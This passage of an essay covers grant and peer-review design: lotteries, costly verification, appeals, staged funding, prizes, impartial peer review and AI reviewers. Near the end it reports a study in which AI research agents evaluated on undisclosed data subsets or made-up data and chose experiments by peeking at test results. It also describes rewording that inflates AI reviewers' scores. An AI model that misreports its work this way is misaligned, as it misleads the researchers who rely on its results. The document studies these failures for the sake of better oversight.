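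| How the funder chooses | Average value of a funded project | Research lost per grant | Net value | Net value with prestige |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best 200 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.01 |
| Random draw from the best 400 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Random draw from the best 800 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.18 |

The lottery funds weaker projects on average but loses less research to proposal writing. When prestige makes people compete harder, choosing the best 200 leaves science slightly worse off than if there had been no grants. The exact figures depend on the example's assumptions, but Gross and Bergstrom show that competitions inevitably become less efficient when there are very few awards. Reviewer errors reduce this inefficiency, because the best applicants gain little from perfecting a proposal if luck decides much of the outcome. A funder might therefore save applicants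 some effort by telling them how much luck is already involved.

The model also predicts that applicants' effort depends on how much a grant is worth and how many there are, whatever the application format. An Australian funder halved the length of its applications in 2014, and researchers then spent more time on them. By the same reasoning, AI tools that make writing easier might lead to more elaborate proposals rather than more time for research.

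In this model, effort never changes the order of the proposals, because better projects always produce better proposals. Gaming therefore wastes time without misleading anyone, and a lottery can't make selection more accurate. A funder mainly worried about mistaking weak projects for strong ones needs a different argument for using a lottery.

### When chance improves accuracy

In *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, Braverman and Garg (2020) study a game like that of Hardt and colleagues, where applicants can game a published rule but not improve. They show that a rule accepting some people only with a certain probability can be more accurate than any fixed rule.

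Suppose 100 applicants with strong projects and 100 with weak ones apply to a funder that uses a checklist. The strong applicants already meet every item. The weak ones can appear to meet them by spending effort worth half a grant. If a full checklist guarantees funding, all the weak applicants fake it, and the funder gets 100 of its 200 decisions wrong. Rejecting everyone would also produce 100 mistakes. But if a full checklist brings only a 50 per cent chance of funding, faking it is no longer worthwhile. The funder then turns away about 50 strong projects and funds no weak ones, so it makes about half as many mistakes.

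This rule is hard to keep to, as are Frankel and Kartik's low weights on scores. Once the applications are in and nobody has faked anything, the funder would do better to fund everyone with a full checklist. Braverman and Garg prove that this problem affects every random rule that is more accurate than the best fixed rule. They suggest that it may be easier to commit to giving evaluators noisier information, and give examples where this improves accuracy and gives more equal treatment to groups that differ in how hard they find gaming.

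Random selection becomes the worse choice if applicants can meet the checklist only by improving their projects. Suppose the missing item is a pilot study that turns a weak project into a strong one, at the same cost of half a grant. Guaranteed funding now produces 200 strong projects, while a 50 per cent chance gives the weak applicants no reason to do the pilot. A 60 per cent chance would persuade them, but the funder would then reject 40 per cent of the 200 strong projects for no benefit. So random selection makes more sense for criteria that people mostly game than for those that lead them to do better work.

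### Who applies when luck matters more

The checklist example also assumes a fixed pool of applicants. In practice, people with weak projects are more likely to apply if they think they might get lucky. In the basic model in Adda and Ottaviani's *Grantmaking, Grading on a Curve, and the Paradox of Relative Evaluation*, an application has a fixed cost, and people know roughly how good their projects are and apply if their chance of success is high enough. When evaluation becomes noisier, the chance of success depends less on merit, so more people apply, and the additional applicants are weaker.

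Suppose the funder has grants for 20 per cent of researchers, and an application costs a tenth of what a grant is worth. Quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If reviewers' errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, applying is worthwhile for about 40 per cent of researchers. Doubling the errors raises the share to about 57 per cent. Lowering the cost of an application, which AI may already be doing, also raises the share. With the smaller errors, cutting that cost to a tenth of its original level raises the share to about 59 per cent.

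The ERC provides some evidence that noisier evaluation attracts more applications. It divides its budget among fields in proportion to the applications they receive. Until 2014 each field competed for money only with others in the same broad domain, and after that with all fields. Adda and Ottaviani used this change to estimate that when evaluation noise in a field was one standard deviation higher, its applications and its share of the budget were 0.4 standard deviations higher. The noise they measured was ordinary disagreement among reviewers, and a deliberate lottery may affect applications differently.

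When a field's budget depends on how many people apply, perfect evaluation can drive all the applicants away. If the budget covers 20 per cent of applicants and everyone knows their rank, the bottom 80 per cent won't apply. The budget then shrinks to cover 20 per cent of those who remain, so most of them drop out too, and this continues until nobody applies. This doesn't happen if the funder awards a fixed number of grants.

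A partial lottery could set off the opposite cycle, in which better odds for middling projects attract more of them and reviewers have less time for each. Gross and Bergstrom leave this out because they assume the rule does not change which projects people have to offer. They note, though, that a lottery might encourage people with unconventional ideas or put off those who have done well under the old system. A funder can limit the inflow by setting a high standard for entry to the draw, but applicants then save less time.

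### A lottery before anyone reads the papers

A lottery can also reduce the number of submissions that reviewers have to read. Tang, Handfield and Garcia (2026), in *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?*, imagine a journal that lets authors enter their papers in a lottery and rejects, say, 10 per cent of the entered papers unread. Reviewers then have more time for the rest. The journal still publishes the same number of papers, so the lottery helps if better reviewing makes up for the good papers it rejects.

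In the model, some authors volunteer because they care about the quality of what they read as well as about their own publications. Those with weak papers enter because they have little chance of acceptance anyway, while those with strong papers stay out. Fewer people enter than would be best for science. Volunteering achieves more than 80 per cent of the possible gain if authors put a tenth of the weight on their own publications, but almost none of it if they put nine-tenths there.

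The main results also assume that reviewers become much more accurate when they have slightly less to read. Tang and colleagues multiply the noise in reviews by the share of papers that remain, raised to a power that they usually set at 8. Removing 10 per cent of papers therefore cuts the noise by 57 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if the power were 1. The formula also implies that doubling the number of papers would make reviews 256 times as noisy, so it can't hold for large changes. Tang and colleagues compare it with data from ICLR but say that precise calibration is difficult. They present the lottery as a thought experiment rather than a policy. In practice, authors might worry that reviewers would find out who had volunteered, since in this model volunteering is a sign of a weak paper.

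### What a good trial would measure

By 2019, at least three funding programmes were using partial lotteries for riskier, more exploratory research: one run by New Zealand's Health Research Council, New Zealand's Science for Technological Innovation programme, and one at the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany. At the time, Gross and Bergstrom knew of no study comparing the efficiency of lotteries and ordinary competitions, so they based their case on the model and on the American and Australian experiences with workload.

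A funder that already runs a draw could test part of the argument fairly cheaply. Before the draw, reviewers would rank all the qualifying proposals, and staff would seal the ranking. Some years later, the funder would compare the high-ranked winners with the low-ranked ones. If the two groups had done about equally well, the funder would have lost little by drawing at random. The funder would also need to ask applicants how many hours they had spent, both in the draw and in some competitions without one, because the lottery's main supposed benefit is saving effort.

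## Checking claims before and after the award

A funder that draws winners by lot does not have to know which applicants are telling the truth, but it can sometimes find out by asking for raw data, interviewing the team or sending an expert to the laboratory. Economists call this *verification*. Lower weights and lotteries reduce what an applicant gains from a false claim, and a reliable check eliminates that gain. Checking everyone costs too much, so the funder has to choose whose claims to check and whether to do it before or after paying out.

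### Whose claims to check

*Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) works out the best procedure for a funder with a single grant to give. Each applicant knows their own *merit*, meaning the value to the funder of choosing them, and wants the grant whatever their merit. A check costs the funder *c* and reveals an applicant's merit exactly. The funder announces its procedure in advance and keeps to it, and it cannot charge applicants.

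The best procedure has a *favoured applicant* and a threshold. All applicants report their own merit. If everyone except the favourite reports less than the threshold, the favourite gets the grant and the funder checks nobody. If anyone other than the favourite reports more than the threshold, the funder checks the highest report, which may be the favourite's, and gives that applicant the grant if the report is true.

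The threshold *t\** solves

E(t) = E(max{t, t\*}) − c

where *t* is the favourite's merit and E stands for the average. The left side is what the funder expects if it gives the favourite the grant unchecked. The right side is what it expects if a rival has merit *t\** and the funder pays to check the better of the two. At the threshold, both options are equally good.

Suppose there are two applicants, each equally likely to have any merit from 0 to 1, and a check costs 0.125. The left side of the equation is 0.5. The higher of the favourite's merit and *t\** averages (1 + *t\**²)/2, so the equation gives a threshold of 0.5. The table compares this procedure with some simpler ones.

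| Procedure | How often the funder checks | Average merit of the winner | Merit minus checking costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draw at random | Never | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Always check the top claim | 100% | 0.667 | 0.542 |
| Check the top claim if it is above 0.5, otherwise draw at random | 75% | 0.646 | 0.552 |
| Favoured applicant, threshold of 0.5 | 50% | 0.646 | 0.583 |

The last two procedures choose equally good winners, but the last one skips the check when only the favourite claims more than 0.5. The favourite would win in that case anyway, so the check would waste money.

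In this example the favourite wins 62.5 per cent of the time, although neither applicant is better on average. The funder can make the procedure fair by tossing a coin to choose the favourite, and it loses nothing by doing so. Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that every optimal procedure is essentially a random choice among the best favoured-applicant procedures. A lottery can therefore be part of the best procedure, but it chooses the favourite rather than picking a winner after every claim has fallen short.

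Funders can often keep the money for another use, such as next year's competition. If that use is worth more than 0.375 in the example, the funder should treat it as the favourite and award the grant only to an applicant whose claim is strong enough and passes a check. If the other use is worth 0.5, the threshold for claims rises to 0.625 and the funder's expected result is 0.623, counting the years when it keeps the money.

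### Why lying does not pay

An applicant who isn't the favourite and whose merit is below the threshold gets nothing by telling the truth. Exaggerating doesn't help either, because a report above the threshold wins only after a check, which would expose the lie. If the rival's claim is below the threshold, the favourite wins whatever they report. If the rival's claim is above it, the favourite can win only by making the highest claim and passing a check. Applicants whose merit is above the threshold would fail the check if they exaggerated, and might lose if they understated their merit.

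So honesty is a best response even for applicants who know what everyone else has reported. A weak applicant does no better by being honest than by lying, since they get nothing either way. Ben-Porath and colleagues suggest a small change to make honesty the safest choice. If the funder catches someone lying, it picks another applicant at random, checks them, and gives them the grant if they told the truth.

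The model treats merit as fixed, but a checking rule that saves money can weaken the incentive to improve a project. Suppose an applicant could raise a project's merit from 0.3 to 0.45. If the funder always checks the top claim, the applicant's chance of winning rises from 30 to 45 per cent. With a favourite and a threshold of 0.5, the same improvement leaves the favourite's chance at 50 per cent and the rival's at zero. Raising merit to 0.6 would give either applicant a 60 per cent chance, a gain of 60 percentage points for the rival but only 10 for the favourite. A funder that wants better projects, and not just a good choice among existing ones, may therefore want to check more often than it would under the formula.

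Applicants can also game the procedure by making their claims harder to check. The funder checks the favourite least often, so it does best to favour someone whose claims are expensive to verify. If checking one applicant costs 0.2 and checking the other costs 0.125, the first becomes the favourite, and the second has to claim more than 0.557 to be considered. A project that relies on private data or a unique instrument could benefit this way. Ben-Porath and colleagues acknowledge that the funder may need a different procedure when applicants can influence these costs. A simple rule would be to give no credit for claims that applicants could have made checkable but didn't.

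### Penalties and unreliable checks

So far, a liar who is caught has lost only the grant. If the funder can also impose a penalty, such as a ban on future applications, it does not need to check every winning claim. Suppose the penalty is as bad for applicants as a grant is good. The funder then needs to check only half of the winning claims, because a liar is as likely to suffer the penalty as to win the grant. The funder spends less on checking per winning claim, so the threshold falls to about 0.35. It checks 32 per cent of the time instead of 50, and its expected result rises from 0.583 to 0.619.

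Penalties matter more when checks make mistakes. Suppose a false claim survives a check 20 per cent of the time. Without a penalty, a rival with a merit of 0.1 has nothing to lose by lying, so even that chance makes the lie worthwhile. A penalty worth a quarter of a grant is just enough to deter it, because the 80 per cent chance of losing that amount offsets the 20 per cent chance of winning a whole grant.

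Heavier penalties also deter honest applicants. If checks wrongly reject 10 per cent of true claims, a penalty worth five grants cuts a truthful applicant's expected gain when checked from 0.9 of a grant to 0.4. Those whom a wrongful penalty would hurt most, such as researchers on short contracts, are the most likely to stay away. A funder could reserve the heavy penalty for clear fabrication and only refuse the grant for other failed checks.

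Ben-Porath and colleagues show that their procedure remains nearly optimal if checks are almost perfect. If checks reveal nothing, the funder should pick the applicant with the best prospects. They don't resolve the cases in between, where most interviews and site visits probably fall. In *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026) find that it is much harder to get honest reports with few checks when those checks are noisy. Their procedures use *proper scoring rules*, which reward people most for reporting what they really believe, but these procedures may not be the best possible.

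### Letting applicants appeal

A funder usually knows something about a project before it pays for a full check, for instance from a quick first read. Kattwinkel and Knoepfle (2019), in *Costless Information and Costly Verification*, ask how the funder should combine this early information with full checks when deciding whether to approve a single applicant. The best procedure is to approve the applicant if the first read is favourable enough, and otherwise to refuse unless the applicant appeals. The funder checks every appeal.

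Suppose 600 people apply, half with strong projects, and the first read is right two-thirds of the time. After that read, the funder accepts 200 strong projects and 100 weak ones. Of the 300 rejected applicants, the 100 with strong projects appeal and pass a full check, while the 200 with weak ones don't appeal because they know they would fail. The funder ends up supporting all 300 strong projects and 100 weak ones, with 100 full checks instead of 600. The proportions come from Kattwinkel and Knoepfle's example of a court that drops weak charges and holds trials only for defendants who plead not guilty.

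Checking everyone who gets a favourable first read and claims to have a strong project would take another 200 checks and keep out all 100 weak projects that would otherwise be approved. The funder should do this unless the damage from each weak project is less than the cost of two checks.

Kattwinkel and Knoepfle prove that the funder loses nothing by showing applicants the result of the first read. In the court example, hiding the evidence from the preliminary investigation can halve the cost of trials if the judge has already fixed how often to acquit each kind of defendant. But a judge who can vary those rates can save as much while disclosing the evidence, by acquitting more guilty defendants when it looks favourable and fewer when it doesn't. The result can fail if a favourable signal directly makes approval less valuable, as well as being evidence about the applicant.

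This result is compatible with the losses from disclosure in the Kenyan experiment, where people changed their phone use to suit a published formula, because Kattwinkel and Knoepfle assume that applicants cannot influence the first read. It supports showing people their scores after they have applied, but it does not support publishing the scoring formula beforehand.

If applicants can influence the first read, weak projects can get through because approvals aren't checked. Suppose half of the 200 weak applicants the funder would have turned down learn to write proposals that pass. The funder then approves 200 weak projects in total, and checking approvals becomes worthwhile once a weak project does more damage than a single check costs. Checking a random sample of approvals would show the funder whether weak applicants were getting through this way.

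Many appeals lead to a second opinion that is no more reliable than the first. Mu (2024), in *Hidden Actions and Hidden Information in Peer Review*, models a journal that lets authors challenge a rejection at a cost, then has new reviewers judge the paper from scratch. Authors know whether their paper is good, and they appeal if the chance of success is worth the cost. The table shows what happens if reviewers accept good papers 60 per cent of the time and weak ones 20 per cent. The cost of appealing is expressed as a fraction of what a publication is worth to the author. The last column shows how much more authors can expect to gain from a good paper than from a weak one, after appeal costs.

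| Cost of appealing | Who appeals | Good papers accepted | Weak papers accepted | Advantage of a good paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No appeals allowed | – | 60% | 20% | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | Authors of good papers | 84% | 20% | 0.48 |
| 0.25 | Authors of good papers | 84% | 20% | 0.54 |
| Free | Everyone | 84% | 36% | 0.48 |

The best cost for an appeal is just high enough to deter people with weak papers. Compared with appeals at a moderate cost, free appeals let more weak papers through and make good work less rewarding. If the journal is lenient, they can even be worse than no appeals. For example, if it accepts 90 per cent of good papers and 50 per cent of weak ones, free appeals cut a good paper's advantage from 40 to 24 percentage points. A journal with limited space would have to raise its standard as more papers got through, but Mu finds that it would still publish more good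 papers if it set the cost well.

Authors who appeal can be required to pay a fee, wait or write a statement. A fee deters authors without money more than those with weak papers, and AI can now write a statement in minutes. A delay, or a limit of one appeal a year, would probably work better, though a delay is hard on people whose contracts are about to end. Mu also assumes that authors judge their own papers perfectly. Authors who wrongly think their papers are excellent will appeal too, so in practice some appeals will be mistaken and others opportunistic.

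### Workflow records as evidence

A check has to reveal something that the submission does not. For pilot results, that could be instrument files, dated notebooks and the analysis code. The researcher who relabelled cell-line measurements as patient tissue wrote applications that looked normal, and a reviewer would have needed the underlying records to notice the relabelling.

AI systems that do research are a good test of how much such records help, because they can log every step. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *The more you automate, the less you see*, examined two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which can take a project from hypothesis to finished paper. The researchers invented a puzzle that would not appear in the systems' training data, in which sequences of coloured shapes had to be sorted by a hidden rule.

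Both systems often tested their methods on only part of the data they had received, or on data they had made up, without disclosing this in the paper. In one example from a preprint of the study (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025), deliberate errors in the data should have limited accuracy to about 70 per cent. Agent Laboratory reported 71 per cent after using an undisclosed subset of the data.

The systems also chose which experiments to report partly by looking at results on the test data, which researchers are supposed to set aside for a final evaluation. Luo and colleagues gave each system five candidate experiments, then swapped the test results so that the worst experiment appeared to have the best results. After the swap, Agent Laboratory picked the best experiment 43.5 per cent of the time, down from 78.5 per cent, and The AI Scientist v2 picked the worst one nearly half the time. This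 is the optimiser's curse again, and a reader who sees only the chosen experiment can't tell how many others there were.

Luo and colleagues then asked an AI auditor to decide whether projects contained particular flaws. Half of them did, so guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time. The auditor judged 53.7 per cent of the projects correctly when it had only the finished paper, and 81.5 per cent when it also had the logs and code. Together with the study's other scores, these figures imply that the auditor with full records caught roughly four-fifths of the flawed projects and wrongly flagged about a sixth of the sound ones.

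The large improvement is a strong reason to ask for records, but the test conditions favoured the auditor. It had rules describing each flaw it was looking for, and the researchers had planted some of the flaws themselves, including all the cases of data leakage and misleading metrics. The tested systems used models from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may make different mistakes.

Flaws may also be less common in practice. If 100 of 1,000 submissions are flawed, an auditor with these error rates would flag about 80 of those and about 140 sound ones. Since most flagged submissions would be sound, a flag would justify a closer look but wouldn't be enough to reject a paper.

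Submitters could game the records too, for example by trying 40 analyses on a private computer and logging only the one that worked. Luo and colleagues warn that their auditor may not cope with deliberate evasion. Records are more convincing if they come from a system the submitter doesn't control, or if the evaluator reruns part of the work. Requiring full records could still exclude projects that use confidential patient data or a company's private software, unless a trusted third party can inspect the records.

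Auditing a few submissions may not be enough to change what people submit. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models a field in which authors choose between exploratory work and work designed for acceptance, while reviewers choose between reading carefully and relying on signals of quality that take little effort to check. Each side's choice can reinforce the other's. Suppose authors gain 1 unit more from exploratory work than from work designed for acceptance when every review is careful, but 2 units less when every review is superficial. If an audit replaces a superficial review with a careful one, the field has to audit more than two-thirds of submissions to ensure that exploratory work is always the better choice. If authors gain only 0.25 units less under superficial review, the threshold falls to a fifth. In the model, a temporary burst of audits can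 also have a lasting effect if it changes the choices of enough authors and reviewers to make careful work worthwhile again.

### Checking the winners

Checking only the people who receive money costs less, and some claims become easier to check once a project is under way. But the funder may be unable to recover the full award from a winner who lied. *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017) studies this problem for a single prize. With many applicants, the best procedure is to shortlist everyone who claims to be above a threshold, add a fraction of the rest, and draw the winner at random from the shortlist.

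Shortlisting some applicants who admit that their projects are weak gives weak applicants something to lose by lying. Suppose a funder has 200 grants and 1,000 applicants, 200 of whom have strong projects. Suppose also that a winner caught lying keeps 40 per cent of the benefit. A weak applicant will then be honest only if honesty gives them at least 40 per cent of a strong applicant's chance of winning. The funder therefore shortlists all 200 strong applicants and 320 of the 800 weak ones, and about 77 grants go to strong projects. If a liar could keep only 10 per cent of the benefit, the funder would need to shortlist only 80 weak applicants, and about 143 grants would go to strong projects.

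Being able to recover money can matter as much as being able to detect lies. A funder could pay out slowly, or hold the university responsible for repayment. Liars would respond by spending the money quickly or making claims too vague to disprove. Strict repayment rules also put off small institutions that could not afford a mistaken demand. The funder should check what applicants said about existing facts, such as their pilot data, rather than whether the project succeeded, because an honest project can fail for unpredictable reasons.

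### Paying in stages

Even an applicant who told the truth may do little work after being paid. Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser (2024), in *Designing Scientific Grants*, write that funders usually can't observe or control how researchers use a grant, and borrow the phrase "take the money and run" for the result. A staged grant reduces this risk by paying for a first phase and continuing only if it goes well, which also lets the funder rely partly on results instead of the applicant's promises.

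Suppose a panel has narrowed the field to 400 projects, half of them strong, but can't tell which. It has money for 200 full grants. If it draws at random, it funds about 100 strong projects. Alternatively, it could give all 400 applicants a fifth of a grant to run a pilot, then use the rest of the money to complete 150 projects. If the pilots reveal which projects are strong, the panel can fund 150 strong projects to completion.

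The advantage shrinks as applicants learn to make weak pilots look good. If half of the weak projects pass this way, they make up a third of the projects that pass, and the funder completes 100 strong projects, no more than with the draw. Researchers can also choose easy milestones, or present work they have already finished as the first phase. Raw records from the pilots would help against the first of these tricks but not the second.

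Staged funding suits work that shows early signs of success. It disadvantages slow fieldwork, theories that may produce no results for years, and people who can't hire staff with a fifth of a grant. A funder could match the stages to the project, but then it would have to judge whether an applicant's slow timetable was reasonable.

Some journals offer *registered reports*, in which they review the question, the method and the planned evidence before anyone knows the results, then commit to publishing if the researchers carry out the plan faithfully. This removes the reward for finding an impressive result by trying many analyses. Researchers could still run the study first and submit the "plan" afterwards, but dated records would make this harder. Liu, Wang and colleagues suggest this approach for AI-assisted research, with AI agents comparing the plan to the records and the final claims.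 They note that theory and open-ended exploration would need different terms, such as a list of results to prove.

### Prizes

A prize pays only for a finished result, so a good proposal alone earns nothing. Carnehl and colleagues describe the Wolfskehl Prize, announced in 1908 for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and awarded to Andrew Wiles in 1997. Mathematicians could agree on what counted as success, which is much harder in early research, where nobody knows what the valuable result will look like.

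Prizes also encourage applicants to select themselves. Suppose an attempt costs 1 unit, and a strong researcher has a one in four chance of success, compared with one in 20 for a weak one. If only one person tries at a time and nobody minds risk, any prize worth between 4 and 20 units attracts the strong researcher but not the weak one, so the funder learns who is strong without reading a proposal.

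Prizes exclude strong researchers who can't raise the money to start the work. They therefore favour people with savings, a permanent salary or a well-equipped laboratory, while grants can pay for equipment and training in advance. A funder could offer small grants to help people compete for a large prize, but it would then need to decide who deserves them.

Larger prizes also make faking the result more tempting. If a convincing fake costs 0.2 units to produce, a prize of 4 makes faking worthwhile unless the judges catch at least 95 per cent of fakes. With a prize of 20, they would have to catch 99 per cent. With a prize, judges therefore need to verify claims at the end, when there are fewer to check but each matters more.

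Honest competitors may cut corners too. Carnehl and colleagues cite evidence from structural biology, where scientists race to publish a protein's shape first. Projects likely to earn more recognition were finished faster but were lower in quality. A prize for the first success could have a similar effect, unless the rules leave time for others to test the result.

### Funding people instead of texts

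Rees and Wilsdon want track records to count for more because a track record is much harder to produce quickly than a proposal. A funder could go further and support promising people for several years, letting them choose their projects. This would greatly reduce the time spent writing applications. Astronomers in one survey cited by Carnehl and colleagues spent an average of 116 hours on each. Carnehl and colleagues also discuss economic theory that supports letting scientists choose their questions in early research, when nobody can tell which ones will be valuable.

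A long record also averages out luck. If presentation affects the score of each piece of work with a standard deviation of 0.5, its effect on the average of ten independent pieces has a standard deviation of 0.16. But averaging doesn't remove the effect of habitual overselling, which raises all ten scores.

Researchers also adapt their careers to the measures funders use. According to Carnehl and colleagues, using citation counts in promotion can draw researchers towards fields where papers get more citations. AI is making both proposals and publication lists easier to game. Luo and colleagues report that AI-generated papers have passed peer review at workshops and a major conference, and warn that this encourages people to submit such papers under their own names to improve their CVs. Instead of relying on publication lists, funders would do better to read a few of an applicant's past papers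 closely, or ask whether other researchers have reproduced the results.

Past funding distorts the comparison too. Suppose two equally able researchers would each publish four papers in five years without a grant, and a grant adds three more. If one wins a grant by luck, the next panel will compare seven papers with four and probably choose the same person again. A funder that has run a lottery can estimate how many papers a grant adds, because chance decided who received one. It can then subtract those papers before comparing records.

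In Ben-Porath and colleagues' model, newcomers lose the most because a funder should favour applicants whose merit is more certain, even if they are no better on average. Suppose an established researcher's merit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75, while a newcomer's could be anywhere from 0 to 1. Both average 0.5. With a checking cost of 0.125, the funder should make the established researcher the favourite and consider the newcomer only if they claim more than 0.60. If both applicants' merit ranged from 0 to 1, that threshold would be 0.5.

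That advice applies to a single grant and leaves out what the funder would learn about the newcomer by funding them. Over many rounds, newcomers who never win a grant have little chance to build a record, even those who would have turned out to be the best. The funder could prevent this by setting aside some grants for people without a record. It could also spend more of its checking budget on them, because it has the least past work by which to judge their claims.

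## Choosing reviewers and testing whether they are being gamed

Outside experts usually have the least to gain from a decision, but they are scarce and often disagree. Fellow applicants know the field and authors know their own work, but both have a stake in the result. AI models can read large numbers of submissions cheaply, but applicants may be able to practise on the same models.

### Fellow applicants

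Merrifield and Saari proposed in 2009 that applicants for telescope time should review one another's proposals, to spare outside reviewers the work. NSF later tried this for grants, and the Gemini Observatory used it for its telescope in Hawaii. The danger is that applicants will rate their competitors unfairly low. Carnehl and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment and a field experiment in which people misreported their judgments of peers, although neither involved research funding.

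Suppose five people apply for one grant, each nominates someone else, and the person with the most nominations wins. The other four have given Ann two nominations and Ben and Carl one each. Ann thinks Ben deserves the grant, but if she nominates him, the two of them will tie. If she nominates Dee, who has no chance, Ann wins.

A procedure is *impartial* if no applicant can change their own chance of winning by changing what they report. The simplest impartial procedure divides the applicants at random into evaluators and candidates. Only evaluators' nominations count, and only candidates can win, so nobody gains by lying. But if one applicant is everyone's first choice, that person will be an evaluator half the time, and the grant will then go to someone else.

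Fischer and Klimm (2014) found a more complex procedure that uses more than two groups. On average, its winner has at least half as many nominations as the most popular applicant. No impartial procedure can guarantee more, as an example with two applicants shows. If Ann and Ben nominate each other, one of them, say Ann, has at most a 50 per cent chance of winning. If Ann then nominates nobody, her chance is still at most 50 per cent, because her choice can't affect it, even though she is now the only person with a nomination.

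A large funder loses much less than this. With 1,000 applicants and 200 grants, it can split the applicants into two halves and let each half choose 100 winners from the other. The 200 best proposals won't divide evenly, but on average only about five of them will lose their place, to proposals that are nearly as good. Carnehl and colleagues report a proof by Niemeyer and Preusser that, under certain conditions, this simple split is close to the best impartial procedure when there are many applicants.

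Impartiality removes only the motive to improve one's own chances. Applicants can still favour friends or their own school of thought, and two applicants in different halves can agree to support each other. Applicants also have no reason to read carefully, since their own chances don't depend on it. The funder could compare each person's rankings with those of others who read the same proposals, and some procedures mentioned by Carnehl and colleagues do cross-check reports. But if the funder penalises disagreement, it will discourage a reviewer from reporting a problem that nobody else spotted.

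### Authors ranking their own papers

An author with several submissions usually has a good idea which is best. In 2021 the statistician Weijie Su proposed the *Isotonic Mechanism* to make use of this. Each author ranks their own papers, and the conference adjusts the reviewers' average scores as little as possible to fit the ranking. If those averages are y₁, y₂, …, yₙ in the author's order, the conference chooses adjusted scores r₁ ≥ r₂ ≥ … ≥ rₙ that minimise

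(y₁ − r₁)² + (y₂ − r₂)² + … + (yₙ − rₙ)²

For example, suppose reviewers give three papers 5, 7 and 3, but the author ranks the first paper highest. The adjusted scores are 6, 6 and 3. If the author had agreed with the reviewers' order, the scores would have stayed the same.

Su proved that an honest ranking gives the author the highest expected payoff under three conditions. The author has to know the true order, and the reviewers' errors have to behave the same way for every paper. The author's payoff must be a sum over the papers in which an extra point is worth at least as much on a high-scoring paper as on a low-scoring one. The adjustment never changes the author's total score, so a false ranking can only move points between papers. A false ranking tends to pull the scores together, while an author with this kind of payoff prefers them spread out.

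The condition on payoffs is the easiest to violate. Suppose an author's two papers deserve 8 and 5.5, the reviewers score both correctly, and the conference accepts anything above 6. With an honest ranking, only the stronger paper gets in. If the author ranks the weaker paper first, both scores become their average, 6.75, and both papers get in.

In 2023, ICML, a large machine-learning conference, asked its authors for rankings and received 1,342, covering 2,592 papers. The rankings did not affect decisions. *Rejoinder* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a reply to commentators, reports that the adjustment would have reduced the mean squared error from 2.55 to 2.17 for authors who ranked two papers, and from 2.16 to 1.00 for the two authors who ranked 17 papers each.

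Prolific authors would therefore get more accurate scores than newcomers. Su and colleagues reduce the gap by dividing long lists into topics and adjusting each topic separately. This changes those errors to 2.10 and 1.35 and still cuts the overall error by about 21 per cent. Only 24.3 per cent of authors had submitted more than one paper, but 77 per cent of papers had at least one such author, so the method could cover most of the conference. It would be less useful to a funder whose applicants mostly send one proposal each.

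The experiment measured error against the average score reviewers would give a paper. If reviewers generally overrate polished papers, an author who ranked a rough but better paper first would appear to have made the scores worse. The results also come from authors who had nothing to gain by lying. With more at stake, they might favour papers on which they are first author or help a student who is about to graduate, and they could learn over several years how the system responds.

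Su and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a low-risk use, in which a senior reviewer takes another look at any paper whose adjusted score differs a lot from its raw score. In May 2026 they reported that ICML was bringing adjusted scores into its decisions and running a randomised experiment on the effect of ranking length. This was the first real test of whether authors stay honest when their rankings affect decisions.

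### How well AI reviewers agree with people

The Spanish foundation La Caixa uses language models to sort grant proposals, according to *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026). Human experts briefly check the proposals with the lowest AI scores. The foundation rejects a proposal at this stage only if the model and two experts all consider it weak. Every other proposal gets three detailed expert reviews, so an applicant who games the model gains only those reviews.

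*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) compared AI scores with human reviewers' scores in four grant calls. The AI scores correlated only weakly with the reviewers' average, though more strongly than individual reviewers' scores correlated with each other. This comparison makes the AI look better than it is, because an average contains less random error than a single score. When the study compared the best model with individual reviewers instead, the reviewers agreed with each other more than the model agreed with them.

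An example shows how both results can be true. Suppose three reviewers' scores correlate at 0.20 with each other, and an AI's scores correlate at 0.15 with each reviewer's. The AI's correlation with the average of the three is then 0.22, so the AI seems to beat the reviewers even though it agrees with each of them less than they agree with each other. A funder that wants to know whether an AI can replace a reviewer should measure how well each agrees with the same set of other reviewers.

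Agreement with the human panels doesn't show that an AI reviewer is accurate, since nobody knows how good the panels were at picking the best proposals. The study suggests that people may be more willing than AI reviewers to fund work on an emerging problem, such as a new virus, or to consider what a field needs. A small Austrian study by Machado (2026) found a similar difference across 139 grant proposals. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, human reviewers were more likely to select proposals that people had rated as more novel, but the AI model GPT-4o was not. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may do better. The result also doesn't show whether the novel proposals deserved the money.

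### Rewording and self-preference

AI reviewers also react to how authors describe their work. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 120 papers submitted to ICLR, 20 from each of six bands of human ratings. Two AI models rewrote each paper in 12 ways, for example with bolder or more cautious claims of novelty. They were told to keep the methods, results and meaning the same. Five AI reviewers then scored the versions, and the table shows the average change in points from the original.

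| What the rewriter changed | Stronger version | Weaker version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emphasis on favourable comparisons in the results | +0.29 | −0.30 |
| Boldness of the claims to novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 |
| Breadth of the claims | +0.14 | −0.29 |
| Prominence of the contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 |
| Formality of the technical language | +0.14 | +0.03 |
| Complexity of words and sentences | +0.02 | +0.01 |

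Complicated prose made almost no difference. Describing a result more modestly hurt a submission more than describing the same result boldly helped it, so an AI reviewer of this kind puts careful authors at a disadvantage even if nobody games it. Emphasising or playing down the evidence changed the chance of a "weak accept" or better by 13 percentage points on average.

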